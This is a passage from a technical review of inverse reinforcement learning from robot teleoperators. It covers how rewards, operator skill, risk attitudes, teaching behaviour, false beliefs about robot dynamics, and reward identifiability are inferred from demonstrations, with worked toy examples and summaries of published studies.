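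The observer can estimate β from a choice with known stakes. Suppose the operator also chooses between two lit routes of 4 and 5 moves, where the dark cell plays no part. The operator should take the shorter one 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. However, telling 62% from 73% reliably takes more than a hundred runs, and the estimate applies to the dark-cell choice only if the operator has the same β in both choices.

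### Estimating skill and reward together

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, treat β as a measure of expertise and infer it along with the reward weights θ. They use Bayes' rule, as Ramachandran and Amir did for the reward alone, but with the policy from the soft Bellman equations. A record with many different choices can separate skill from preferences, because changing θ makes particular places more or less attractive, whereas changing β makes the operator more or less consistent everywhere.

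They tested this on simulated operators who drove a robot across five randomly generated floor plans with preferred roads, slow zones, busy areas and areas to avoid. The observer saw 20 runs. Fixing β at a wrong value made the loss about 100 times as large as with joint inference. This comparison is harsh because the wrong value always came from a different skill group, as if the observer had mistaken a novice for an expert. Joint inference usually identified the right skill group after five runs, while the weights took about 15. Its loss was about six times as large when the operator's true weights and skill were not among the candidates the observer considered.

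They then applied the method to six people who had each marked roads and no-go zones on the plan of a simulated warehouse and driven a robot through it once. The method rated three of them as skilled and three as unskilled. Two of the unskilled drivers took the longest routes and broke their own rules most often, so their ratings make sense. The third took 132 steps, almost as few as the driver with the shortest route, and went the wrong way on a road no more often than that driver did. Two explanations fitted the third driver's record about equally well: a skilled driver who didn't care about the roads, or an unskilled one who didn't care about the no-go zones.

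Another driver never entered a no-go zone, yet the method assigned zero weight to avoiding them. Nobody knew the drivers' true preferences, so these estimates could not be checked directly, and one run per person is very little data.

### Mistakes that repeat

A skill level describes how often an operator goes wrong, but not whether the operator goes wrong in the same place every time. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves the robot to another cell. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and otherwise took the best ordinary route.

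Error here is the amount the truly optimal policy loses under the inferred reward. With maximum entropy IRL, the average error was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with twenty, so the extra demonstrators hardly helped. With the "good enough" constraints, the same increase in demonstrators cut the average error from 0.389 to 0.043. Maximum entropy IRL tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of these demonstrators walked past most of the portals. The constraints allow every demonstrator to be wrong by a fixed amount, and together they rule out many rewards that would fit the common mistakes.

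The comparison used β = 1 for everyone. Fitting β might have narrowed the gap, but no value of β describes someone who uses one portal every time and overlooks the other 19. Kim and colleagues also prove that both softmax fitting and ranking can leave an error of fixed size, no matter how close a mixture of the demonstrators is to optimal behaviour.

Their own method needs an ε for each demonstrator, which a real observer rarely knows. They suggest starting with a large value and lowering it while checking how well the result performs.

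### Operators who weigh the worst outcomes

Expected reward treats a 10% chance of losing 10 as equivalent to a certain loss of 1. Many people would rather take the certain loss. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues replace the expected cost with a coherent risk measure:

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_i q_i Z_i$$

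$Z_i$ is the cost of outcome *i*, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of probability distributions over the outcomes. The operator evaluates each plan under the distribution in the set that gives it the highest expected cost. If the set contains only the true probabilities, the operator is risk-neutral. A common risk-averse measure averages the costs of only the worst outcomes, say the worst fifth.

Suppose the dark cell has no penalty of its own, but the robot has a 10% chance of hitting something there, which carries an unknown penalty *c*. A risk-neutral observer with β = 1 values the short route at −2 − 0.1*c* and infers from the ten runs that *c* ≈ 34. If the operator considers only the worst fifth of outcomes, collisions make up half of them. The short route is then worth −2 − 0.5*c*, and the same runs give *c* ≈ 6.8. A learner that used 34 would then overestimate the harm of a collision fivefold.

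Singh and colleagues infer $\mathcal{Q}$ and the cost weights together. Ten people drove a simulated car behind an erratic one and tried to stay as close as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car had a 30% chance each of holding its course, speeding up or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. Each model learned from one minute of a person's driving, then predicted another minute.

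For all ten drivers, the risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral one. Its error was 2.6% to 22% lower, with an average reduction of about 11%. The largest gain came from a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. For this driver, the risk-sensitive model inferred a 50% to 85% chance of braking, well above the true 30%. The two models gave the driver almost the same cost weights, which suggests the improvement came from the treatment of risk.

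However, nobody told the drivers the probabilities. The cautious driver may have disliked risk or believed that the leading car braked more often than it did, and either would produce the same driving.

### Care as evidence of danger

An operator who keeps the robot away from an edge shows that a fall would be bad, but not how bad. In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) infer the severity from how careful the operator is. They use a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one side. Each move has a direction and a care level *k*, and goes as intended with probability $1 - 2^{-k}$. Each extra level of care adds the same penalty, κ.

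A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose every failed move is a fall with penalty *D*. Raising the care from *k* − 1 to *k* cuts the chance of a fall by $2^{-k}$, which is worth doing only if $2^{-k} D \ge \kappa$. An optimal operator who stops at *k* also shows that the next level wasn't worth its cost. Together,

$$2^{k}\kappa \ \le\ D \ \le\ 2^{k+1}\kappa$$

An operator who chooses level 6 therefore treats a fall as between 64 and 128 times as bad as one level of care. The upper limit is useful because the method extends Ng and Russell's, which can return the largest penalty its settings allow when there is no such limit.

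From 100 runs of an optimal program with 14 levels of care, the method recovered the severity of the fall. A maximum entropy method without information about care greatly underestimated the severity from 10,000 runs, though its grid also differed in having no random moves. The human test was a proof of concept with one very well-informed player, one of the paper's authors, who did ten runs and held a key down longer to be more careful. The inferred rewards varied a good deal but still captured the severity.

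Teleoperators don't usually enter a care level, so Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using the speed of their actions instead. An operator may slow down because a person is standing near the robot or because the video is lagging, so the observer would have to rule out lag before treating slowness as a sign of danger.

### Demonstrators who teach

Operators who know that a robot will learn from them may behave differently from operators who just want the job done. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who chooses paths by what an observer would conclude from them:

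$$P_{\text{showing}}(\text{path} \mid R) \ \propto\ P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid \text{path})^{\alpha}$$

The observer in this formula uses Bayes' rule and assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task. A larger α means a more determined teacher.

A demonstrator who is trying to teach can make a penalty look larger than it is. Suppose the dark-cell penalty is 3 and the teacher thinks the observer is deciding between 3 and 0. An operator who just does the task with β = 1 takes the long route 73% of the time. A teacher with α = 2 takes it 93% of the time, because it is better evidence that the penalty is 3. An observer who mistakes the teacher for an ordinary operator, and considers every possible penalty, will estimate *d* ≈ 4.6.

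Ho and colleagues compared showing with doing in two online experiments. In one, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. The doing group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the showing group earned one based on how well a partner would do after watching them. For two of the goals, one direction of approach identified the goal more clearly than the other. The showing group chose that direction in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the doing group.

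In the other experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points. Those who were teaching walked over safe colours when they could have used plain tiles, and went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others.

These loops are mistakes by the usual standard, but an ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm recovered the rewards better from the teachers, even though it assumed that everyone was simply doing the task. Exaggeration does little harm when the question is whether a tile is safe, but it could do more when a decision depends on the exact size of a penalty, as it does once the lit corridor gets longer.

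Teleoperators can teach in a similar way. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) put a block outside the robot's initial view and had operators pick it up with the nearer arm. When the operators could see the block directly, the policy trained on their demonstrations chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials. When they had the same view as the robot but already knew where the block was, the policy chose correctly in 53%. When they first leaned the robot over to look, the policy chose correctly every time. Leaning over wastes time if the operator already knows where the block is, but the robot needs to learn to do it.

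### What real operators do

Some of the best evidence for trusting operators is how much they improve. In the Maniformer team's study, six people who collected data continuously for five to seven weeks began at about 180–400 successful items per hour and ended at 790–1,030. An observer has good reason to assume a high β for someone at the end of that period. But these operators started at between a fifth and a half of their later speed, so an observer that assigns each person a single β for all the weeks will misjudge both the early and the late recordings.

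The control device can matter as much as practice. The team compared three ways to control a mobile robot that had to pick an object off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when the hand controllers operated every part of the body, and 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist and the operator's headset moved the base and head. An observer that leaves the device out of its model might infer that the slower operators were less skilled or disliked moving the robot's base.

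Delay has a similar effect. In a simulation, operators took about 13 seconds to reach a 2 cm target, 26 seconds with an extra delay of 200 milliseconds, and 62 seconds with 800. They overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and steered back.

These corrections carry over into a cloned policy. The team trained four policies to move blocks, each on 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. Between the cleanest and the worst mixture, the policies reproduced about 90% of the extra distance but only 45% of the extra jerkiness, and the time to finish rose from 25.3 to 32.6 seconds. Jerky movements partly averaged out, as random slips should, but the detours did not. The experiment covered one task and one type of policy, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

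Researchers have known for some time that the operator's skill matters. *robomimic*, a benchmark from 2021, included recordings from proficient operators and from groups of mixed skill. *Learning to Stack* (2026) credits the benchmark with drawing attention to data quality and the choice of learning algorithm.

More recent work tries to improve the data during or after collection. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, point out that novices often complete a task with stalls, repeated corrections or joints near their limits, so success alone is a poor test of a demonstration. Their system measures jerkiness, idle time, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how often commands reach their limits. After each run it tells the operator what to change. In a pilot study with three novices, the one who received this feedback improved faster than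 the other two, but with so few people that could easily be a difference between individuals.

Narayanan and colleagues also describe several methods that select data after collection. SCIZOR removes steps that make little progress or repeat others. CUPID ranks demonstrations by their effect on how well the trained policy performs, and DataMIL estimates how much each one helps the policy learn the task. Neither CUPID nor DataMIL measures how close the operator was to optimal, so a clumsy run that shows how to recover from a bad grasp could score higher than the hundredth copy of a perfect run.

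Selecting which runs to keep can mislead an observer that infers rewards from them. If only short, smooth runs remain, the operators will seem to have cared a great deal about short, smooth movement, whatever they actually wanted. In the two-route example, a filter that discards every run longer than 3 moves would leave two runs, both through the dark cell. The Maniformer team recommends judging demonstrations by path length, continuity and duration, but makes an exception for movements that gather information. Without that exception, the filter might discard the runs in which the operator leaned the robot over to find the block.

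## When the operator misunderstands the machine

Suppose a robot moves along a line of cells. Each push on the joystick increases its speed by 1 cell per step, starting on the next step. The operator thinks a push moves the robot one cell. To reach a target 3 cells ahead, they push three times and let go. The robot is then on the target but travelling at 3 cells per step. Three pushes back bring it to rest 6 cells past the target.

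Each of the first three pushes would have been right for the robot the operator had in mind. The mistake is in the believed dynamics, the transition model in the operator's head, written here as $\tilde T$. Softmax choice can still describe the operator, as long as the Q-function uses that model:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The robot follows the real $T$. If an observer assumes the operator also plans with $T$, and the operator accelerates up to a target and shoots past it, the observer will infer that the target was further away or that the operator chooses almost at random. Operators who underestimate the delay also overshoot, because they turn until the picture looks right, and by then the robot has turned too far.

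### Steering by the wrong model

People do make this kind of error. *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants used a joystick to steer through a virtual landscape to a target they had seen only briefly. The inertia changed from trial to trial. With the least inertia, the joystick roughly set the speed, and with the most, it roughly set the acceleration. For a given target distance, people travelled further when there was more inertia, so they had not fully allowed for it. The correlation between inertia and error in distance was 0.36 when they could see the ground move and 0.52 when they sat in the dark on a moving platform.

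The team then modelled each person's estimate of the inertia as a compromise between the true value and a fixed expectation. When they recomputed where people would have thought they were stopping, the dependence on inertia disappeared. This is partly a result of the fitting, because they had chosen the model's parameters to make the errors in these recomputed positions small. But a simpler model, in which people ignored changes in inertia, failed whenever the ground was visible. Participants never found out how close they had come, so an operator who drives the same robot every day should do better.

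Practice may not remove the problem. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) studied two monkeys that moved a cursor through a brain-machine interface and hit nearly every target. The researchers had designed the link between neural activity and cursor movement, so they knew the real dynamics exactly. They estimated the dynamics each monkey seemed to expect, assuming that it always meant to go straight to the target. The mismatch between the expected and real dynamics explained roughly 65% of the movement errors. The monkeys accounted correctly for the delay in visual feedback. Visual information took at least 100 to 133 milliseconds to affect their commands, but they aimed from the cursor's current position rather than where they had last seen it.

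### A false belief in place of a penalty

In the two-route example, let *d* be 0, so the dark cell is no worse than any other, and suppose the robot always leaves it at the first attempt. The operator, however, believes that each attempt to leave succeeds only with probability *p*. They expect to need 1/*p* attempts, so the short route has an expected cost of 1 + 1/*p*, against 4 for the long one. With β = 1, eight long runs in ten give

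$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{p}\right) - 4 = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} = 3 + \ln 4 \approx 4.39, \qquad p \approx 0.23$$

The operator expects the short route to take about 5.4 moves, but it takes 2. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of this belief. If every value of 1/*p* from 1 to 11 was equally likely beforehand, the 95% range for *p* is about 0.15 to 0.32. The estimate of *p* also depends on β and rises to 0.27 if β is 2.

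A penalty of 3.39 with no false belief explains the same runs equally well. So does any combination that satisfies *d* + 1/*p* = 4.39, such as a penalty of 2.39 and a belief that half the attempts fail. The observer can work out either value if it knows the other, but needs a further assumption to get both.

### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to estimate the rewards, the believed dynamics and the real dynamics from one set of demonstrations. They choose all three to maximise

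$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, R, \tilde T) + \log T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The first term measures how well the model explains the demonstrator's choices, which depend on the rewards and the believed dynamics. The second measures how well it explains what happened next, which depends only on the real dynamics.

The search starts with transition probabilities estimated by counting and a guess at the rewards. It solves the soft Bellman equations, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the total, adjusts every parameter in the direction that improves it, and repeats. If the demonstrator takes an action more often than the model predicts, the search can raise the reward for that action or the believed chance that it leads to a valuable state.

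The formula allows the dynamics the demonstrator believes in, $\tilde T$, to differ from the true dynamics, $T$. In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assume that the demonstrator knows the true dynamics, and they use one set of parameters for both. The demonstrator's choices then provide evidence about the true dynamics, even in situations the log hardly covers.

Suppose the observer knows that *d* is 0 and assumes that the operator understands the robot. On both short runs in the log, the robot left the dark cell at the first attempt, so counting gives *p* = 1. But an operator who knew it was that easy would have taken the short route 88% of the time, and this one took it only 20% of the time. Maximising the combined formula gives *p* ≈ 0.24, which is a sensible correction to two lucky attempts if the operator knows the robot well, but copies the operator's mistake into the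 observer's own model of the robot if the operator is wrong.

The main test used a satellite image divided into a grid. A move succeeded 80% of the time in open terrain but only 30% in forest, so the demonstrator had to weigh shortcuts through the forest against longer, safer routes. The observer had to estimate two reward weights and 45 transition parameters. With more than 3 demonstrations, joint estimation predicted the demonstrator's behaviour significantly better than two methods that estimated the dynamics separately. With more than 12, it also did so on a second map, using the rewards and dynamics it had learned on the first.

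This is good evidence that a policy carries information about transitions. But the conditions were favourable, since the simulated demonstrator followed exactly the choice rule that the method assumes. The demonstrator also had no false beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could detect them.

### Fitting beliefs on tasks with known goals

An observer can estimate people's beliefs more easily when it already knows what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. Economists can reasonably assume that the players want to win the game, so they could use the players' choices to estimate how the players think each serve affects their chances. Economists more often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities,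 and use the choices to estimate preferences.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply the first approach to people controlling machines. They give the user several training tasks with known rewards and assume that the real dynamics are known too. They also assume that the user's beliefs stay the same throughout. For each task $i$ they fit a separate Q-function, but one believed transition model $\tilde T$ has to serve for all the tasks:

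$$\min_{Q_1, \dots, Q_n,\, \tilde T}\ \sum_{i} \sum_{(s,a)} -\log \pi_i(a \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

This fit does not use the next states in the log, because they show what the machine did and not what the user expected. In practice, the algorithm replaces the strict constraint with a penalty on violations, and in continuous problems it checks the constraint only at sampled states and actions.

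One training task is not enough, because if the user only heads for one target, the data also fit a user who believes that every button leads straight there. Adding a second target makes that explanation much less plausible. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the user's possible mistakes, so that a user may confuse one action with another but can only expect results that some real action could produce.

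They first tested the method on simulated users who had the direction buttons mixed up in a 7 × 7 grid. The estimates improved with more training tasks. The restriction helped when the user made the same mix-up everywhere, but gave uneven results when the mix-up differed from cell to cell. Ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL could not recover the user's rewards from these demonstrations until it used the estimated beliefs. A version of Herman and colleagues' joint estimation did better than chance, but much worse than fitting the beliefs first on known tasks.

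Another simulated user, like the operator at the start of this section, thought the controls set speed when they actually set acceleration. The user swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. From 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks, the algorithm correctly estimated that the user expected no inertia.

### Correcting the command

Once the system has an estimate of $\tilde T$, it can help the user without knowing the new task. It takes the user's command $a^h$, works out what the user expects to happen, and carries out the action whose real result is most similar:

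$$a = \arg\min_{a'}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde T(\cdot \mid s, a^h)\ \big\|\ T(\cdot \mid s, a')\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Reddy and colleagues tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The team could not observe the players' beliefs about the game's physics directly, so they compared 100 random settings of the physics to see which best explained the unassisted play. The best match was a game that ran more slowly than the real one, which fits their observation that people crashed as though they had underestimated gravity.

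With the corrections, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (*p* < 0.0001 for both). The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, but this change was not statistically significant.

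The corrections clearly helped, but the study is weaker evidence of what the players believed. A slower game is easier for anyone with ordinary reactions, even someone who understands gravity. The study had no third condition in which the game simply ran more slowly, so it can't separate false beliefs from slow reactions. The estimated model was also the same whether it came from one player or from earlier players, so the results don't show that the method can tell one person's misunderstanding from another's.

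### A prior on the expert's accuracy

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave both the rewards and the believed dynamics open, and add a prior on how accurate the expert's beliefs are. They maximise the average, over the recorded steps, of

$$\log \pi(a \mid s;\, R, \tilde T) + \lambda \log \tilde T(s' \mid s, a)$$

The observer chooses λ in advance. If λ is 0, the believed dynamics only have to explain the expert's choices. As λ grows, they also have to predict what really happened. Herman and colleagues tested a version that amounts to λ = 1, because it uses one transition model for both purposes, although Wei and colleagues compare it to a λ near zero.

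In the two-route example, both recorded attempts to leave the dark cell succeeded, so the second term is highest at *p* = 1. Raising the penalty *d* to 3.39 then explains the detour as well as before. Any λ above zero therefore breaks the tie in favour of a real dislike of the dark cell. This conclusion is correct if the operator knows the robot, but wrong if *d* is 0.

Wei and colleagues are mainly interested in a different effect of λ. When λ is high, the believed dynamics have to match the log where it has data but can vary elsewhere. If the model predicted a good result somewhere the expert never went, the expert's decision to stay away would look like a mistake. Fitting the expert's choices therefore tends to make the model predict poor results in states the log doesn't cover. A policy that plans with this model stays close to the states the log covers, which protects it from errors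 in the dynamics.

Accurate dynamics matter a great deal in this setting. Wei and colleagues prove that the difference in value between the learner and the expert is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma (C+1) R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon_T}$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how badly the learned policy predicts the expert's actions, and $\epsilon_T$ measures how badly the model predicts the results of those actions. $R_{\max}$ limits the size of the rewards, and $C$ limits how much the learner's distribution of visits can differ from the expert's. With γ = 0.99, the first error is multiplied by 100, and the square-root term is multiplied by 9,900 before the other constants are included.

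On a 5 × 5 grid, setting λ too small made the estimates of both the reward and the dynamics worse. The expert walked from one corner to the opposite one, and only the far corner carried a reward. The method's reward estimates sum to 1 across all the cells, so the correct value for that corner was 1. With λ = 0.001, the corner got 0.21, and some cells far away got 0.12. The estimated dynamics also included impossible diagonal moves, mostly toward the goal, because a belief in short cuts can explain the expert's progress as well as a reward can. The corner got 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10, and both settings produced far fewer impossible moves.

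The larger tests used three simulated robots, three datasets for each, and ten expert runs for learning the rewards. The two versions of the method beat the alternatives in six of the nine combinations and nearly matched the best alternative in two more. They clearly lost in one, where the data covered little of what the expert did and the method may have been too pessimistic. These are strong results for learning a robust policy from a fixed log, but they provide little evidence about misguided operators, which Wei and colleagues leave for future work.

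### What the learner should copy

A learner that takes over from a misguided operator should aim for the result the operator intended and find its own commands to achieve it. In the example with inertia, the operator pushed three times to make the robot stop 3 cells ahead, when the right commands were one push, two steps of coasting and one push back. Behavioural cloning would reproduce the three pushes, and more demonstrations from the same operator would only increase the cloned policy's confidence in them.

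Correcting commands one at a time may not be enough either. Once the robot is at cell 1 and moving at 2 cells per step, it will be at cell 3 on the next step whatever command it receives. A learner that has used the operator's believed dynamics to infer the target can plan the whole movement with the real dynamics and start braking in time.

If *d* is 0 in the two-route example, the learner should take the short route, while a system that only forecasts the operator should keep the operator's false belief in its model. But the learner may choose the wrong explanation. If it treats the detour as a misunderstanding and *d* is 3.39, it incurs a penalty of 5.39 on each run instead of 4. If it treats the detour as a preference and *d* is 0, it incurs 4 instead of 2. The added penalties, 1.39 and 2, are similar, but the first would be much larger if the dark cell contained a staircase.

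The operator's beliefs can also change during the demonstrations. Suppose the operator's estimate of 0.23 came from 3 successes in 13 earlier attempts to leave the cell. The two successful exits in the log raise it to 5 in 15, or one in three. The short route now has an expected cost of 4, the same as the long one, so the operator should start taking each half the time. An observer that assumes a fixed belief will average over this change, so its forecast for the eleventh run will be out of date.

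### Animals and recent work on operators

Neuroscientists want to estimate beliefs for their own sake. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) assume that an animal has noisy senses and acts optimally according to its own internal model of a task, which may be wrong. They first train a network to act well under a range of possible models, then look for the model that makes the animal's recorded actions most probable, so they don't have to solve a new decision problem for every guess. The method recovered the internal models of simulated agents that had to steer to a briefly visible target, much like the people in the joystick experiment, but the paper doesn't apply it to real animals.

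Some recent work tries to handle odd operator behaviour without estimating beliefs. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) points out that people move less naturally through a robot than with their own bodies, so the usual model of smooth human movement fits teleoperation badly. The paper uses a model that allows sudden jumps instead. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the link between behaviour and rewards directly from examples. This can handle any kind of false belief, provided new demonstrators make the same sorts of mistakes as those in the examples.

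Other researchers try to correct the operator's understanding of the robot. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) measures the gap between what a teacher thinks a robot has learned and what it has actually learned. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses explanations to bring a user's expectations and the robot's models closer together. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm moves to show which goal the software has inferred. In user studies, people understood the system better and put less effort into controlling it. *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026) uses a controller, in simulation, that estimates how much the robot feels like part of the operator's body and adjusts the feedback accordingly.

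None of these systems estimates what the operator believes about the robot's dynamics, but any of them could change those beliefs. If an operator's recordings come from before and after such a system was installed, the observer should fit the believed dynamics separately for each period.

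## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Ten runs leave a 95% range for *d* of 2.1–5.5, which would shrink to about 3.2–3.5 if the operator took the long route in 800 runs out of 1,000. But no number of runs would show whether the operator dislikes the dark cell or wrongly expects the robot to get stuck there, because a penalty of 3.39 and a belief that leaving takes 4.39 attempts both predict the long route in 80% of runs.

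Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many different reward functions fit a demonstrator's behaviour even when an observer knows the policy and the transition model. The observer can learn both to any accuracy by counting if the demonstrator keeps returning to every state and sometimes takes every action there.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

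Ng and Russell showed that an observer that assumes exact optimality can never rule out a reward of zero everywhere. Assuming softmax choice instead does rule it out here, because an operator with that reward would take each route half the time.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number *c* multiplies every Q by *c*. The best action stays the best, so an exactly optimal demonstrator behaves as before. If the demonstrator chooses by softmax, the exponent is βQ, so its behaviour changes unless β is divided by *c*. An observer can therefore work out the scale of the rewards if and only if it knows β.

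Rescaling all the rewards by the same factor doesn't change what a learner should do, so researchers usually treat this ambiguity as harmless. Rescaling only some of them can change it. Suppose the operator's real β is 0.5 and the real *d* is 4.77. An observer that assumes β = 1 could fit the runs by halving both penalties, to 0.5 per move and 2.39 for the dark cell, and would still recommend the right route on any map. If it fixes the penalty at 1 per move, it gets *d* = 3.39 instead, which can lead to the wrong route when the map changes.

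Tran and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward is safe only when runs have a fixed length or the observer otherwise controls for length. In the two-route example, adding 1 to every reward removes the penalty for ordinary moves, which raises the long route's total reward twice as much as the short route's.

Potential shaping is harder to spot. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

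$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every route from the same start changes in value by the same amount, so $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. With γ = 1, this requires Φ to be zero at the goal. Subtracting the same number from every action's Q changes neither the best action nor the softmax probabilities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that this also holds for the soft Bellman equations.

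For example, let Φ be 3.39 in the dark cell and zero elsewhere. The penalty is now 1 for entering the cell and 4.39 for leaving it, whereas before it was 4.39 for entering and 1 for leaving. The short route's total penalty is 5.39 in both cases, so the operator behaves identically.

The two rewards can lead to different routes if the exit gets slippery and half the attempts to leave fail. If the operator minds entering the dark, the short route has an average total penalty of 4.39 + 2 = 6.39. If every attempt to leave carries the 4.39 penalty instead, the average total is 1 + 2 × 4.39 = 9.78. A learner that could also take a lit route of 8 moves, with a total penalty of 8, would go through the dark under the first reward and around it under the second.

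Economists proved that shaping is the only ambiguity left when the demonstrator follows the soft Bellman equations and the observer knows β, γ and the transition model. But it leaves a lot open. Cao and colleagues count the unknowns: with *n* states and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards to find, and the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. In Price and Boutilier's maze of 339 cells, that is 1,356 rewards and 1,017 numbers. The missing 339 are the values of the cells, and the observer can choose them freely. For any choice of $V$, the reward

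$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

reproduces the policy exactly.

The economists' remedy is to fix the reward for one action in each state. Kang cites a study of bus engines that fixed the cost of a new engine and inferred the other payoffs. The equivalent in the two-route example was the assumption that leaving the dark cell is an ordinary move. Kang calls this a normalisation because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. But it is still an assumption about the operator, and the slippery exit shows how it could mislead a learner.

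For many purposes, it doesn't matter which of the equivalent reward functions a method infers. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function with 360 million parameters that its developers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved route quality by 16–24%, and any equivalent function would also work for recommending routes on the same roads.

### Watching in more than one environment

A second environment can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if two demonstrators share a reward function but face sufficiently different transitions or discount factors, only one reward function fits both, up to an added constant. The observer has to know both demonstrators' transitions and discount factors.

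The slippery exit is such an environment, provided the operator knows about it. With β = 1 and the original 4-move lit route, an operator who minds entering the dark cell would take the short route in about 8% of runs, compared with about 0.3% for one who minds leaving it. A hundred runs would usually be enough to tell the two kinds of operator apart.

If two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the estimated reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a set of demonstrators to identify the reward, and this condition is easy to check in small problems. It also shows when the data are sufficient to train an optimal agent for a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous.

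An observer that can choose the operator's environments needs few of them to infer the operator's reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that the number of experiments grows only logarithmically if the observer can impose any transitions it likes. Nobody has that much control over a real robot, but the paper also shows that when the choice is limited, picking the most informative experiment at each step is nearly optimal. In teleoperation, an experiment could mean closing a corridor or slowing the wheels and watching what the operator does.

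If the observer has to guess the experts' discount factors, the inferred reward function can be wrong even when it is the only one that fits the behaviour under that guess. In a toy problem with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried pairs of discount factors in steps of 0.01. For every pair, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

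New environments don't necessarily separate a false belief from a dislike either. If the lit route has *L* moves, the operator's preference for it depends on 1 + *d* + 1/*p* − *L*, where *d* is the operator's dislike of the dark cell and *p* is the believed chance of leaving it at each attempt. Changing *L* can reveal the sum *d* + 1/*p*, but not *d* and *p* separately. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the wider problem where the agent's model of the world is as uncertain as its rewards, and works out which actions remain possible in a new setting.

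### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

So far the observer has known how the operator's choices follow from rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what it can infer without that knowledge. They define a planner as any rule $p$ that turns a reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. It covers the choice rule, false beliefs, habits and every other bias. They give the observer perfect knowledge of the environment and of the policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Their argument has four steps:

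1. Every reward function fits. For any *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and always returns the observed policy.
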